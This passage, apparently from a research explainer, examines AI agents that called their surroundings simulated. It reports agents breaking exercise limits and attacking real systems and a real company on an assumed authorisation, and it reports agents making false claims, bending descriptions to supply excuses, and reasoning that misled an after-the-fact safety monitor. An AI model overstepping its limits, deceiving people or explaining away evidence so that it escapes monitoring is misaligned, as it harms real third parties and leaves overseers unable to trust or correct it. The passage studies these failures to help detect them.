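Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may have contributed to Astra's misconduct. After early tests, they had made the simulation more realistic, for instance by giving the model that ran it tools to handle details it kept getting wrong. In the later study, Astra still called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main experiments with edited summaries. Astra did break the limits of its exercise, which is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the people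 outside those limits are real.

### Mistaken belief or bent reasoning

Mythos 5 may simply have been mistaken in the July incident. Cybersecurity exercises often contain invented companies and staged people, so an agent has some reason to expect them. The summaries could also have preserved an early error. Once a summary calls somebody a "persona", the agent that continues from it takes this as fact and may never recheck it. If the agent was simply mistaken, clearer information should prevent the harm.

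The other explanation is that the agent's reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that let it finish the task. The institute's researchers favour this explanation for Mythos 5 and call it motivated reasoning. They have good evidence against a simple mistake, because the agent continued after they had removed the misleading words and supplied the correct information, and its bad arguments all favoured the same conclusion.

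Anthropic similarly revised its view of its own cases. Its September assessment covers four incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it available. In July, the company had explained the first three largely as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

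Several experiments led to this correction. When the company edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the agent had been during the task. Several times in the original run, the agent had responded to a sign that the environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was.

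A defender of the first reading could still object that the agent had a strong expectation but no motive. Someone convinced that an exercise is staged will explain away contrary evidence even with nothing to gain. The separate copies were not given the task, but they also had not seen the earlier conversation that created the expectation. To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to keep the evidence the same and change only what the agent stands to gain from a conclusion.

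An experiment in *Trilemma* comes close to this, although it concerns an excuse and not a simulated person. A colleague asks an employee, Alice, for an hour of help at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes a meeting at the same time. When Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent asked the colleague to move the appointment, or declined that hour, in 58 of 62 runs. When she privately wanted to avoid him, her agent explicitly cited the appointment as a reason for refusing to work with him in 28 of 70 runs, and usually presented it as fixed. The appointment was equally movable in both cases, but the agents described it differently depending on whether Alice had a use for an excuse.

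In the main version of the office simulation, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false before they made it. Of these, 18 argued the doubt away before sending the message, and 12 ended up treating the false claim as true. In a further test with 100 agents, telling agents never to lie barely changed how many made false claims (28, compared with 30 without the instruction). But only 12 of the 28 first acknowledged that the claim was false, compared with 21 of the 30. Taraz and colleagues call this a small effect. It suggests that the agents skipped the doubt instead of becoming more honest.

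The evidence suggests that biased reasoning explains what Mythos 5 did, but it doesn't show that the agent secretly knew the truth. Other cases may have different causes. In another Anthropic incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it was using was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the error. This looks more like a mistake, but when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model continued its attack in most of the reruns. In a third incident, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that the exercise allowed it. The model was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

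It is still unclear where the biased reasoning comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, but they lack access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic has that access and found examples of biased reasoning in its training records. But the examples did not become more frequent during training, which counts against the idea that its training tasks directly reward such reasoning. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

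The institute's researchers acknowledge further limits. All their scenarios are cybersecurity exercises, so the results may not apply to a shop or an office. They rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what determines the models' behaviour. Their reruns took place in simulations, and some models noticed this. Anthropic has published its own analysis of the July incident, and the institute is sharing the records with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for a separate review.

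### What it means when an agent says "this is simulated"

An agent that called everything simulated would be right in every simulated test and wrong everywhere else. To judge how well agents can tell the difference, researchers therefore need to know how often agents call something simulated in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of agents.

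Even a rate that low can produce many false claims, because real use is far more common than testing. Suppose a company runs 1,000 simulated tests and a million real sessions, and its agent calls its surroundings simulated in 89% of the tests and 0.76% of the sessions. The agent would make the claim 890 times in tests and 7,600 times in real use, so about nine in ten of these claims would be false. The two percentages come from different kinds of work, so this result is only an illustration. But it shows why a developer should not dismiss an agent's misconduct in a test just because the agent said nobody was real, since it may say the same about real people.

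False claims can also mislead the programs that monitor agents. Anthropic tested new monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the company's Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Other monitors, which can block actions while the agent is working, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor is safer if it judges an action by the effect it would have on a real person, even when the agent claims the person is simulated.

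The opposite problem is an agent that behaves well because it suspects a test, and detecting this requires evidence from real use. The refund shop could let its agent talk to real customers while an employee approves every payment before money leaves the shop. The shop could then compare how often the agent tries to break the rules with real customers and with simulated ones. The approval step should look the same to the agent as an ordinary payment, or the agent may treat these conversations as a test too.
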